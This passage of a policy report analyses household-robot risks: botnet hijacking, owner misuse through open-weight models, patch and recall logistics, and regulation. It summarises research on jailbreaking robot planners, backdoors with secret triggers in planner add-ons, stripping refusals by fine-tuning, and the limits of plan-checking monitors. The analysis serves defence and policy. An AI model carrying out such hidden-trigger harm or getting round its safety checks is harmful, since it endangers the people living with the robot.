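A better defence is that owners can see what their robots are doing. The owner of an infected TV box may not notice, because it still plays films, but a robot that picks up a knife and follows someone is hard to miss. If attacks happened one after another, news of the first would lead many families to switch their robots off. Owners would get no such warning if the malware let the robots do their chores as usual until a set time, perhaps when most owners were asleep, and then made them all attack at once.

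Suppose an attacker controls 50,000 robots and each can kill at most one person. If owners stop 95% of them in time, 2,500 remain, too few to cause 3,000 deaths. If owners stop only 90%, 5,000 remain, and 3,000 people die if 60% of those robots kill someone. To stop enough robots in time, owners would need a switch that physically cuts the power, because hijacked software could block a spoken command or a phone app.

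Criminals who make money from a botnet have good reason not to use it for mass murder, since owners would unplug the machines. But they also rent their botnets to strangers, and some botnet operators may be willing to endanger people themselves. The US complaint against the Ottawa suspect alleges that he ordered a "swatting" attack on Brundage, a false emergency report meant to send armed police to the target's home.

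### Shared firmware or scattered owners

Shared firmware, the basic software built into a device, explains the scale of these failures better than scattered ownership does. The TV boxes and photo frames that Kimwolf infected came from many obscure brands, but according to Krebs on Security they relied on a handful of circuit boards with no apparent security. UniPwn worked on four Unitree models for a similar reason. All Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, according to the vulnerability database run by NIST, the US standards agency.

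In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the malware and sold access to criminals, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it*, described the malware as a backdoor built into the firmware. Even careful owners could not have prevented the infection, because the boxes were already infected when they bought them.

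Scattered ownership did make the botnets harder to clean up. Nobody had the authority to repair or disconnect all 3 million devices, and most owners couldn't easily tell that theirs was infected. Buyers also helped create the problem by choosing cheap boxes that promised free films. In CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, blamed the growth of botnets on people buying "weird internet-connected stuff".

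But control of these households' devices was not fully dispersed. The households owned the devices but did not choose the firmware, and few could have inspected or replaced it. The botnets are therefore weak evidence against letting families choose their own robot software. Even with that choice, many families might pick the same few popular programs. A worm could then spread through every robot running one of them, and there might be no maker with the duty or the means to fix the program.

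## Misuse by owners and the debate over open-weight models

Owners who want to hurt someone with a robot don't have to hack it, because it already follows their commands. The main obstacle is the safety limits in its software, and an owner who runs an open-weight model can remove many of those. With millions of owners, some will probably try. How much this adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on what a robot lets them do that they couldn't do without one.

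### What a robot adds for someone who means harm

A robot lets its owner act from a distance. NEO's owners can pilot it from anywhere in the world, so an attacker could be in another country when the robot hurts someone. Some people who could never stab anyone themselves might also find it easier to order a robot to do it.

Robots are less helpful to an owner who wants to stay anonymous. A robot left at the scene has a serial number, and one that relies on its maker's servers may leave a record of who gave which command. An owner who runs all the software at home could delete those records, but the police would still have the robot and its serial number.

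A robot doesn't get tired or lose its nerve, and since it can recharge itself, it could watch someone for weeks. One person could also command several robots without accomplices. The table compares these advantages with what the same person could do by other means.

| Means | Where the attacker has to be | What could identify the attacker | How long it can keep going | How many one person can use at once |
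|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | Next to the victim | Witnesses, fingerprints, DNA | Minutes | One pair |
| Ordinary car | At the wheel | Number plate, street cameras | Hours | One |
| Consumer drone | Up to a few kilometres away | Serial number, radio signal | About half an hour | Several, with the right software |
| Household robot like NEO | Anywhere with a connection | Serial number, customer account, maker's records | About four hours per charge | As many as they can buy and keep charged |

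The table leaves out force, and a robot as light as NEO can exert far less of it than a car. A healthy adult is also more dexterous than any robot on sale. A household robot therefore adds very little to what an attacker could do in person. It adds more if the attacker wants to be elsewhere, or if the victim lives with the robot and cannot fight back.

Owners can also attach weapons to their robots. The company Throwflame makes Thermonator, a robot dog built from Unitree's Go2 and fitted with a flamethrower. A YouTuber used a voice command to get it to shoot flames at him, according to Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*.

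### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technology. This is a better measure of misuse than the total harm someone could do with a model, which is what most discussions count. In a country with five killings a year per 100,000 people, a million people without robots would kill about 50 people a year. If owning a robot made them 10% more likely to kill, the marginal risk would be five deaths a year. Counting every killing that involved a robot would overstate the danger, because some of the killers would otherwise have used another weapon.

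Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. An analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences that exist without them. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easy it is to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

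Suppose an owner wants a robot to injure a relative at home while the owner is away, and has replaced the maker's AI model with an altered open-weight one. The attacker is one person with one robot, some computer skills and a right to be in the victim's home. Even without robots, the risk is substantial because people who live together can attack each other with whatever is in the kitchen. The main existing defences, the police and the courts, would still work fairly well because investigators could easily trace a robot found beside an injured person to whoever controls it.

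Evidence of extra risk is thin. Researchers have shown that the AI models in robots will plan harmful acts, but nobody has measured whether owning a robot makes people more likely to attempt an attack or to succeed at one. Switching to an open-weight model adds less risk if owners can already trick the maker's closed model into hurting someone. New defences look feasible, including limits built into the hardware. The assumption that robots will stay clumsy is the one most likely to fail.

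A single robot therefore adds little to the danger its owner poses, though it adds more if the victim is a baby or bedridden. A catastrophe would require something more, such as one person commanding many robots or using a robot to help make a far more powerful weapon.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps don't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI itself takes over, and those scenarios matter for household robots.

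### How owners can remove the safety limits

Many robots use a language model as a planner. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) explains that if someone asks for a sliced apple, the planner turns the request into simple steps, such as finding the apple, putting it on the cutting board and picking up the knife. Other software then turns each step into movements.

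Makers can train the planner to refuse harmful requests, give it standing instructions about what the robot must not do, and have a second program check each plan for safety. They can also cap the robot's speed and force in the software that runs the motors.

Training stores the refusals in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An owner who has the weights can train the model on new examples, which is called fine-tuning, until it stops refusing. The standing instructions and the checking program are even easier to remove, because they run on a computer the owner controls. With a closed model on the maker's servers, the owner can only send requests, and the maker can record them, block them or close the account. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that some developers let customers fine-tune closed models, which can weaken their safety limits too.

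An owner who downloads a model also may not be able to run it on the robot, because the maker can lock the hardware so that it runs only approved software. A family with a NEO gets 1X's model, whatever else is available online.

Safety limits are hard to get right in a robot even when its owner leaves them in place. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A chatbot can refuse everyone who asks how to build a bomb, but a robot cannot refuse every request to pour water, so it has to understand what is in front of it. Barez therefore argues for protections that work even when the AI is wrong, such as an emergency brake.

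### Tests of robots given harmful orders

In 2024, researchers built a program to jailbreak robots, which means getting their AI models to bypass safety limits. They tested it on the Go2 robot dog, a wheeled robot that used ChatGPT, and a self-driving simulator. Penn Engineering reported that the program succeeded 100% of the time on all three. The models in those tests are long out of date.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. In tests that Barez described in June 2026, several AI-controlled robots refused openly violent commands but did hazardous things when researchers disguised the request. One commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places to put a bomb. Barez gave no success rate. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warned that robots already on the market inherit these weaknesses from the language models inside them. Robey also worked on the 2024 tests,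 and Barez co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the three sources are not independent.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and sorts attacks by the part of the system they target: perception, reasoning, planning, physical action, or the memory and tools of more autonomous robots. Errors can spread from one part to the next, so a robot that misidentifies an object can make a bad plan and then a dangerous movement. The review lists unstable planning under jailbreaks among the problems researchers have overlooked.

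A second AI model can catch some harmful plans before the robot acts on them. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) created harmful versions of 750 plans for household activities, with additions ranging from fire hazards and poisoning to throwing away someone's keys. Six language models then judged the plans. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful ones, but Phi-4 caught only 50.7%. The weaker models did worst when other steps separated the harmful steps, because each step looked innocent by itself.

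Checking plans one step at a time helped the weaker models but made some of the better ones more prone to false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmless rose from 7% to 31%. That share would be much higher in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless, and a family tired of false alarms might switch the checker off. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a checker is mainly useful against outsiders and accidents, since a malicious owner with full control can delete it.

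People who neither own nor hack a robot may also be able to misdirect it. UC Santa Cruz (2026) described attacks in which outsiders misled the AI models that steer cars and drones. Restricting who can buy a robot would not prevent such attacks.

### A robot model with a hidden trigger

In October 2026, DeGeurin reported on an experiment in which a robot meant to slice an apple cut a model of a human hand instead. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York had planted a backdoor in its planner, a hidden behaviour set off only by a secret trigger word in the request.

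The technical paper behind it is *MuTRAP* by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025). Developers often adapt a large general-purpose language model to a particular job, such as working in a kitchen, by adding a small set of extra parameters. The Binghamton team tampered only with these extra parameters. They tried this with seven models of up to about eight billion parameters and gave each one two triggers.

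The compromised models produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time when a request contained a trigger, and behaved normally in at least 99.4% of cases when it didn't. They also remained just as good at chores. In a simulated home, compromised versions of five of the models completed 45% to 71% of simple tasks on average, compared with 37% to 69% for the clean versions. An owner who tried out the robot for a week would therefore have no reason to suspect anything.

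These success rates are for written plans. Al Nahian and colleagues gave no success rate for the demonstration with the robot arm, toy knife and toy hand. Planners that fail at so many ordinary tasks would presumably also fail at some harmful ones. The models were also small, so the results may not hold for the much larger ones now available.

For people who download robot models, the most worrying part is that the backdoor is in an add-on. Someone could confirm that the main model is an exact copy of the original and still install a compromised add-on from a stranger. Al Nahian and colleagues also expect multiple triggers to weaken existing detection methods, which look for a single strong link between a word and a bad result. If 100,000 households installed the same compromised add-on, they would share a hidden flaw even though each family controlled its own robot.

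Closed robots are vulnerable too. The attacker in the experiment only needs to supply the training data or influence how the model is adapted, so a backdoor could enter a big company's product through a careless or corrupt supplier. If the company discovered the backdoor, it could fix every robot at once, but nobody could do that for households that had downloaded the add-on themselves.

An attacker who relies on a trigger word still has to get it to the robot. *Silent Sabotage* (Yang, 2026) studies a backdoor triggered by a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions, so no one has to say a trigger word. The backdoor worked almost every time in simulations with various robots and language models, and could make a robot stop or collide with something.

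### The case for open-weight robot models

Supporters of open weights would answer that outsiders can at least test the models for such backdoors. But the weights don't show how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Investigators can therefore test a model but can't trace where suspicious behaviour came from.

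Open weights also make owners less dependent on one company. A family that runs its own model can keep camera footage inside the home and keep using the robot if the maker goes bankrupt. A government can't change the family's software by pressuring the maker. Outside robotics, Mozilla cites farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model on their phones, even where there is no signal. Nobody can switch that model off remotely. This independence is the strongest argument for openness to anyone worried about one controller commanding a million robots.

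The argument that open models increase diversity is weaker, because customised copies of one model can keep its weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that because people can customise open models, products built on them may behave less alike and fail together less often. They compare relying on a few AI models to relying on Intel and ARM processors, which were so widely used that the Meltdown and Spectre flaws created security risks around the world.

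### The case against, and the hacking evidence

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they are public. They can stop distributing the model, but people keep their copies and can pass them on. Developers also cannot see what people do with a model that runs on a home computer. If someone discovered that a popular model could make robots act violently, its developer could publish a safer version but could not make anyone install it.

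The best recent evidence on the misuse of open-weight models concerns hacking. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, can build complete cyberattacks by itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published the study for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the result.

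Researchers at Epoch AI, which does not sell a rival model, found that GLM-5.3 is at least as capable as this suggests. They had the model study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*). GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, and an attack cost only about $1,000 in computing.

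In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from this sort of work as low. They knew of no evidence that criminals were using open models to find software flaws automatically, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools. The Firefox experiment makes that rating hard to defend today, though it doesn't show that criminals are using open models this way. Some people who had played down the danger are reconsidering, including Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a rush of critical security flaws that October. Defenders can use open models too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

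Open-weight hacking models may make household robots more dangerous than open-weight robot models do. An owner who removes the safety limits from a robot model gets one robot that will obey harmful commands, while someone who removes them from a hacking model might break into thousands of other people's robots without owning one. Requiring every household robot to run closed software would not prevent such break-ins.

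Banning open weights altogether might slow such attackers down, but it would also remove the benefits for inspection and independence. Politicians in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A US ban would have left copies of GLM-5.3 on computers in other countries.

### How far open models are behind

Open models are only months behind closed ones, so society has limited time to prepare for what they could do next. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The gap grows every day until a better open model comes out, and Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights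 became public in November.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Raschka notes that labs may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the true gap longer.

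By any of these measures, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably be available within a year in a downloadable model whose safety limits users can remove. This delay helps defenders only if they can act in that time.

These figures cover general AI models, and robots need physical skill too. Open models are already available for planning, since all seven in the Binghamton experiment are free to download. Some resources for robot control are also open. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues mentioned releases by Unitree and by Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI for robots. But open developers generally don't receive the records of everyday use that help closed developers improve their models, as Kapoor and colleagues observed. A company with thousands of robots in homes can learn from mistakes such as dropped cups. Open models could therefore be further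 behind closed ones in handling objects than in using language, though no index comparable to Raschka's or Epoch AI's measures this.

### Robots can't be copied like weights

The open-weight debate is an imperfect guide to robots because each robot has to be built, unlike a model file, which anyone can copy for almost nothing. Suppose an attacker wanted 3,000 robots, enough for a catastrophe if each killed one person. Even at $4,900 each, the price of Unitree's R1, they would cost $14.7 million. The order would equal about 8% of all humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, so the seller would notice.

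The attacker would then have to store, charge and move the robots. If each used as much power as NEO, running all 3,000 would take about 630 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of 500 American homes. Getting them to their targets would take a convoy of trucks, which police could stop. Governments can also check robots at the border, require sellers to record who buys them, and seize them from people who break the law, none of which they can do reliably with model weights.

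In another respect, robots are more dangerous than the models in the open-weight debate. A chatbot's harmful answer does nothing until a person acts on it, but a robot can carry out its own plan immediately, and nobody can undo a serious injury.

The cost of hardware mainly protects against someone building a private robot force from scratch. It protects much less once millions of families own robots, because those machines are already charged and close to people. A dangerous new model could spread to the robots as easily as any other file, if their owners or makers installed it.

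## Getting patches and recalls to robots already in homes

A dangerous flaw discovered in a household robot stays in every robot already sold until someone repairs it. A maker can send new software to a connected robot overnight, but a cracked joint needs a technician with a spare part. The case for central control is strong here because one company can repair a million robots whose owners might never do it themselves. Records from routers and cars give a rough idea of how large that advantage is.

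### From report to repair

A software repair takes four steps: someone reports the flaw, engineers write a fix, the maker releases it, and the robot or its owner installs it. The steps before installation can take longer than installation itself, though owners who don't install updates get much of the blame. SharkNinja's entire 141-day delay came before release, when owners had nothing to install. In January 2014, an outside security test showed Fiat Chrysler's American company that some of its car radios had an open communications port that accepted commands from strangers. The company began closing the port in newly built cars that July. Owners of older cars got the fix only in July 2015, 18 months after the test, according to the chronology FCA US (2015) sent to the car-safety regulator.

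Releasing a fix can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and attack machines that haven't been updated. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed this. An update may also fail to solve the problem, so someone has to test it. Nobody had confirmed a fix for UniBLEed when Laflamme disclosed the vulnerability.

### Counting robot-days

Exposure, measured in robot-days, is the number of unrepaired robots multiplied by the number of days they stay unrepaired. Ten robots unrepaired for one day add as much exposure as one robot unrepaired for ten days.

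Suppose a million robots share a flaw and the maker releases a fix. With automatic updates, the share of unrepaired robots falls steadily to 5% over two weeks and stays there, perhaps because the remaining robots are offline. If owners have to install the fix themselves, half of the remaining robots get it every 90 days. After t days, 1,000,000 × 0.5^(t/90) robots are still exposed, which is 79% of them after 30 days.

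| | Automatic updates | Manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| Robots exposed after 14 days | 50,000 | 898,000 |
| Robots exposed after 30 days | 50,000 | 794,000 |
| Robots exposed after a year | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Robot-days in the first 30 days | 8.2 million | 26.8 million |
| Robot-days in the first year | 24.9 million | 122 million |

After a year, the two fleets look almost the same, but the manual one has had about five times as much exposure. It takes 389 days to fall to 50,000 unrepaired robots, compared with 14 days for the automatic one. If 50,000 hijacked robots were enough for a catastrophe, an attacker would have more than a year to use the flaw in the manual fleet.

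Robot-days are a good measure of the risk from random faults, such as a motor that occasionally seizes, because each extra day brings a few more accidents. They work less well for attacks, where the harm depends more on how many robots are exposed on the day of the attack.

Under automatic updates, about 70% of the first year's exposure comes from the 5% of robots that never get the fix, so a maker that already updates quickly would gain more by finding those robots than by finishing the rollout a day sooner.

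It also has time to test each fix on a few robots first, a precaution that would have limited the CrowdStrike failure. If a robot maker first sends a fix to 10,000 robots and watches them for a day, the other 990,000 wait a day longer. That adds 990,000 robot-days, or about 4% of the year's total, while a two-week trial would add more than 50%.

### Routers and cameras

Home routers show the risk when makers don't produce updates. In 2020 Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, studied 127 current home routers from seven large makers. According to midian182's *Study of home routers shows many unpatched and affected by vulnerabilities*, more than a third had received no update in the previous year, and many had hundreds of known flaws. The study is six years old. It examined the software that makers had published, not how many households had installed it, so households with the flawed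 routers would have been exposed even if they had installed every available update.

Makers may not know, or may not disclose, which of their products have a flaw. Researchers at Arizona State University measured how many more routers and cameras are vulnerable than were known to be, as deVos describes in *Researchers race against routers and hackers*. The article advises people to replace such devices every four to five years, because they often stay in use long after anyone thinks about them. That is affordable for a router, but replacing a $20,000 robot that often would cost a family at least $4,000 a year.

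Cars provide better evidence on how fast repairs spread, because US manufacturers must report the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for two years after a recall. Car recalls also cover physical defects, which no software update can fully repair.

### Finding the owner

Repairing a physical defect requires the maker to find the owner, the owner to respond, and someone to collect or visit the robot. Losses compound across these steps. If a maker finds 90% of owners, 80% of those respond, and technicians complete 95% of the resulting repairs, the completion rate (the share of affected robots that get repaired) is only 68%.

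The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which would oversee many household-robot recalls, held a workshop on recall effectiveness in 2017. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 recall cases closed in the 2014 to 2016 financial years. This overstates the rate for products already in people's homes, because it includes products that manufacturers, distributors and shops still had in stock.

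People often quote a much lower correction rate from the same workshop, about 6% for products already in consumers' hands. Williams's report doesn't contain that figure, but the 6% and 65% rates are compatible. If 63% of recalled units had never reached a buyer and companies corrected all of those, correcting 6% of the rest would give 65% overall.

The underlying data are also incomplete. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that for recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of firms had submitted more than three-quarters of their monthly progress reports.

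Williams reported that recalls work best when the company contacts buyers directly, which requires knowing who they are. Car makers have a big advantage because owners must register their vehicles with the state. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), the average completion rate was 73.4% for vehicles recalled in 2024. The average for each year's recalls since 2014 has been between 61% and 74%. For child seats, tyres and other equipment, which have no such register, ten of the twelve annual averages from 2021 to 2024 were below 30%.

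A household robot has no number plate either, but if it is connected and has a customer account, its maker may have better information about its owner than a car maker does. The maker could also show a recall notice in the app or have the robot announce it, which isn't possible with a child seat or a tyre.

Recall completion also varies with how quickly owners learn of a remedy and how old the vehicles are. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that about 80% of vehicles were repaired when owners heard within 60 days that a remedy was available, but only about half were when the wait exceeded a year. From 2018 to 2022, the completion rate was 84% for recalls whose oldest vehicle was up to three years old, 34% where it was four to nine, and 63% where it was ten or more, so completion doesn't fall steadily with age. These are correlations, and NHTSA has no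 data on owners' incomes or how seriously they took each defect.

Owners tend to wait longer for a remedy when a vehicle recall is large. NHTSA reported that manufacturers had a remedy ready within 60 days for 79% of recalls between 2021 and 2025, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Large robot recalls could also be slow if there are too few technicians. If each technician can make five home visits a day, 1,000 technicians would need 200 working days to repair a million robots. Owners could perhaps post a 30 kg NEO back to 1X in a large crate, but not a much heavier humanoid.

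The physical repair would be slow, but a maker might use software to make the robot much less dangerous until the technician comes. For example, the maker could stop a robot with a weak shoulder from lifting anything heavy.

### Takata, Jeep and Tesla

Three US car recalls show how much the method of repair matters. The slowest involved air bags made by Takata. They used ammonium nitrate, which can become unstable after years of heat and moisture and burst the air bag's metal canister, throwing shrapnel into the car (Fortune, 2022). Manufacturers recalled more than 67 million of these air bags in the United States, and the explosions have killed 28 people and injured at least 400 (Hamilton, *Stellantis's FCA Issues Do Not Drive Warning for Cars*).

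Fiat Chrysler began recalling more than four million vehicles with faulty driver's-side air bags in the summer of 2015. By the end of September 2016 it had repaired 30% of them, and notices to 407,078 owners had come back as undeliverable, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-313* (2016). Manufacturers also ran short of replacement parts, so the low repair rate was not due to owners alone.

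Persistent outreach can help a lot. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for one especially dangerous group, the 2006 Ford Rangers that owners were not supposed to drive, rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October. Even so, about 225,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles were still unrepaired in February 2026, when the company told owners not to drive them, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*. FCA US instructed dealers to tow each one in or repair it at the customer's house (*Stop-Drive for All Unrepaired Takata Airbag Equipped Vehicles*, 2026). Some of these owners had ignored the free repair for more than a decade.

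The same manufacturer did much better with the radio flaw. In July 2015 a magazine described how researchers had used the flaw to affect a vehicle's brakes, steering and engine remotely. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million Jeeps and other vehicles and posted owners USB sticks with new software. Owners could also download the software or go to a dealer, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017).

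The most effective step required nothing from owners. By 23 July, two days after the article, the mobile network Sprint had blocked the port for every affected vehicle in the country. After that, an attacker had to be within about 30 metres, and the company said this risk applied only to the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot. The block did not remove the flaw, and US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a government advisory, warned that the software was "still vulnerable until patched".

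The block allowed time for the slower repair. Fiat Chrysler reported that 38% of the vehicles had been repaired by the end of September 2015, 80% by June 2016 and 98.6% by early 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The total rose from 80% to 96% in one quarter, and NHTSA says it cannot independently verify manufacturers' repair counts. Its investigators reviewed 30 complaints of possible hacking and confirmed none, according to *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*.

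A household robot on a mobile connection could get the same protection from its network provider. A robot on home Wi-Fi is harder to protect this way, because a million homes use many different internet providers. The robot maker could block the attack on its own servers, but only if the attack passes through them.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars because the controls of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. It sent the fix over the air. Tesla had updated 90% of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

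| Recall | How the repair reached the vehicle | Repaired after about three months | Repaired by the fifth quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takata air bags (Fiat Chrysler, driver's side) | A dealer replaced the part | 7% | 26% |
| Fiat Chrysler radios | USB stick, download or dealer visit | 38% | 96% |
| Tesla Autopilot | Over-the-air update | 90% | 98% |

The method of repair does not explain the whole difference. The Fiat Chrysler vehicles with the radio flaw were at most about three years old, while many of the vehicles with Takata air bags were much older and had been resold. The two software recalls reached nearly the same completion rate, which suggests that over-the-air delivery mainly saves time. Tesla took until the third quarter of 2024 to pass 95%, so it may be too optimistic to assume that robots will reach that level in two weeks.

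The Tesla case also shows that delivering an update does not guarantee that the defect is fixed. In April 2024, after 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. A robot maker could likewise report that 99% of its fleet had a safety update even if many owners had switched off the part needed to fix the defect.

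Over-the-air repairs are becoming more common. From 2021 to 2025, recalls that manufacturers repaired at least partly over the air covered about 21 million US vehicles, roughly one in seven of all recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA figures.

### Robots that nobody repairs

Over-the-air updates help only as long as someone keeps writing them. A maker may go bankrupt, stop supporting an old model, or lose track of a robot after its first owner sells it. If the robot still works, its new owner has no obvious reason to throw it away.

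Suppose robots last ten years, makers support them for five, and sales are the same every year. Half of all robots in use would then be unsupported. If sales instead grew 95% a year, close to IDC's forecast for humanoids, only about 3% would be. Unsupported robots would therefore look like a minor problem while sales are growing fast and become a much bigger one after sales level off.

Resale makes the owner harder to find, so 1X's ban on reselling NEO should help the company in a recall.

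Bankruptcy could give a malicious buyer control of the robots, because the company's servers and signing key are assets that can be sold. A court selling them to pay the company's debts might accept the highest bid without asking how the buyer plans to use a hundred thousand robots. If nobody buys the key, or the company destroys it, no one can use it to send the robots malicious updates or fixes.

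Households that choose their own software are better placed if a company disappears, because someone else can write a fix. But an obscure program with only a few hundred users may have nobody to write one, and when a fix does exist, households still need to find out about it.

### The FCC's waiver for security updates

Governments can cut off updates by accident. In October 2025 the FCC tightened its rules so that makers of equipment on its national-security Covered List could no longer make "permissive changes", which other manufacturers can make to an authorised device without getting it certified again. The ban covered both Class I changes, which do not degrade the device's certified characteristics, and Class II changes, which require test results and an acknowledgement from the FCC. Class I changes generally require no filing and can include security updates.

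When the FCC added new foreign-made robots to its list of covered equipment on 28 July 2026, robots it had already authorised became covered too. The rules would then have prohibited security fixes for those robots, leaving known flaws open in machines the agency considered dangerous. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026, DA 26-789) waived that prohibition the same day. Until at least 1 January 2029, robots authorised before 28 July 2026 can keep receiving software that "mitigate[s] harm to U.S. consumers", including security fixes and updates that keep them compatible with new operating systems.

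The FCC had already dealt with the same problem twice. It listed foreign-made drones on 22 December 2025 but issued a waiver for their updates only 30 days later. When it listed home routers in March 2026, it issued the waiver the same day. Both waivers were due to expire in 2027, but FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended them to at least 2029. The agency's engineers also plan to recommend that the commissioners consider making them permanent.

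If the robot waiver lapses in 2029, a robot bought at the end of 2026 will be about two years old. The waiver also permits updates without obliging a foreign maker to write any, and a company that can no longer sell new models in the United States has less reason to spend money on old ones there.

The waiver also keeps open a channel that hostile actors could use to take control of the robots, which is the danger the security agencies had warned about. The FCC judged that cutting off the fixes would be worse.

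### Duties in the EU and the UK

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require updates for hardware and software products on the EU market, but not yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Most other duties begin in December 2027.

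Reporting a flaw does not yet oblige the maker to fix it, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Get Ready* (2026). But it does make the flaw harder to ignore, because manufacturers must tell affected users, and a national incident response team can do so if they are too slow. Such notice might have helped the owners of robots made by Energize Lab, which did not respond to warnings.

From 11 December 2027, makers of new products will have to state a support period and fix security flaws throughout it. The law firm Pinsent Masons says this period should match the product's expected lifetime and generally last at least five years. It quotes European Commission guidance that five years is "a floor, not a default". Another law firm, Matheson, says the period can be shorter if the product has a shorter expected life. Security updates must also remain available for at least ten years after the product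 goes on sale, which helps people who buy used robots that the previous owner never updated.

A third law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the act's duty to fix flaws generally applies to robots sold before that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty applies however old the product is, and continues after support ends. The maker of a robot sold in 2026 could therefore have to report an attack in 2032 without having to fix the flaw that allowed it. If an older robot gains new abilities through updates, whether its flaws must be fixed may depend on whether those updates count as a substantial modification.

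In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords, the weakness that Mirai exploited. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum length for that period, so a maker can comply by publishing a short one.

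These duties do little once a maker has gone out of business, because a regulator can fine a company that refuses to write a fix but cannot make a bankrupt company hire engineers to write one.

### What fast repair costs

A maker that can repair a million robots in two weeks can also reprogram them that quickly. So can a thief with the maker's signing key, or a government that pressures the maker's executives. Manual updates slow down repairs as well as unwanted reprogramming.

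The earlier examples allow a rough comparison of manual and automatic updates. Suppose one serious flaw is discovered each year, and 50,000 hijacked robots are enough for a catastrophe. Manual updates leave at least that many robots exposed for about 375 days longer than automatic ones, or roughly one extra year per flaw. But automatic updates add the risk that someone captures the update channel, which has a 1% chance of happening each year in the earlier examples. The two methods are therefore about equally dangerous if attackers have a 1% chance per year of turning an unpatched flaw into a mass hijacking. If their chance is higher, automatic updates are safer.

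For robots that attackers can reach over the internet, the chance is probably well above 1%, given how cheaply AI can now turn published fixes into attacks. But the calculation leaves out deliberate misuse by the maker or a government. If such misuse adds 3% a year to the risk of automatic updates, the chance would have to be about 4% before they became the safer choice. Several serious flaws a year would favour automatic updates again, because each flaw would add another long period of exposure.

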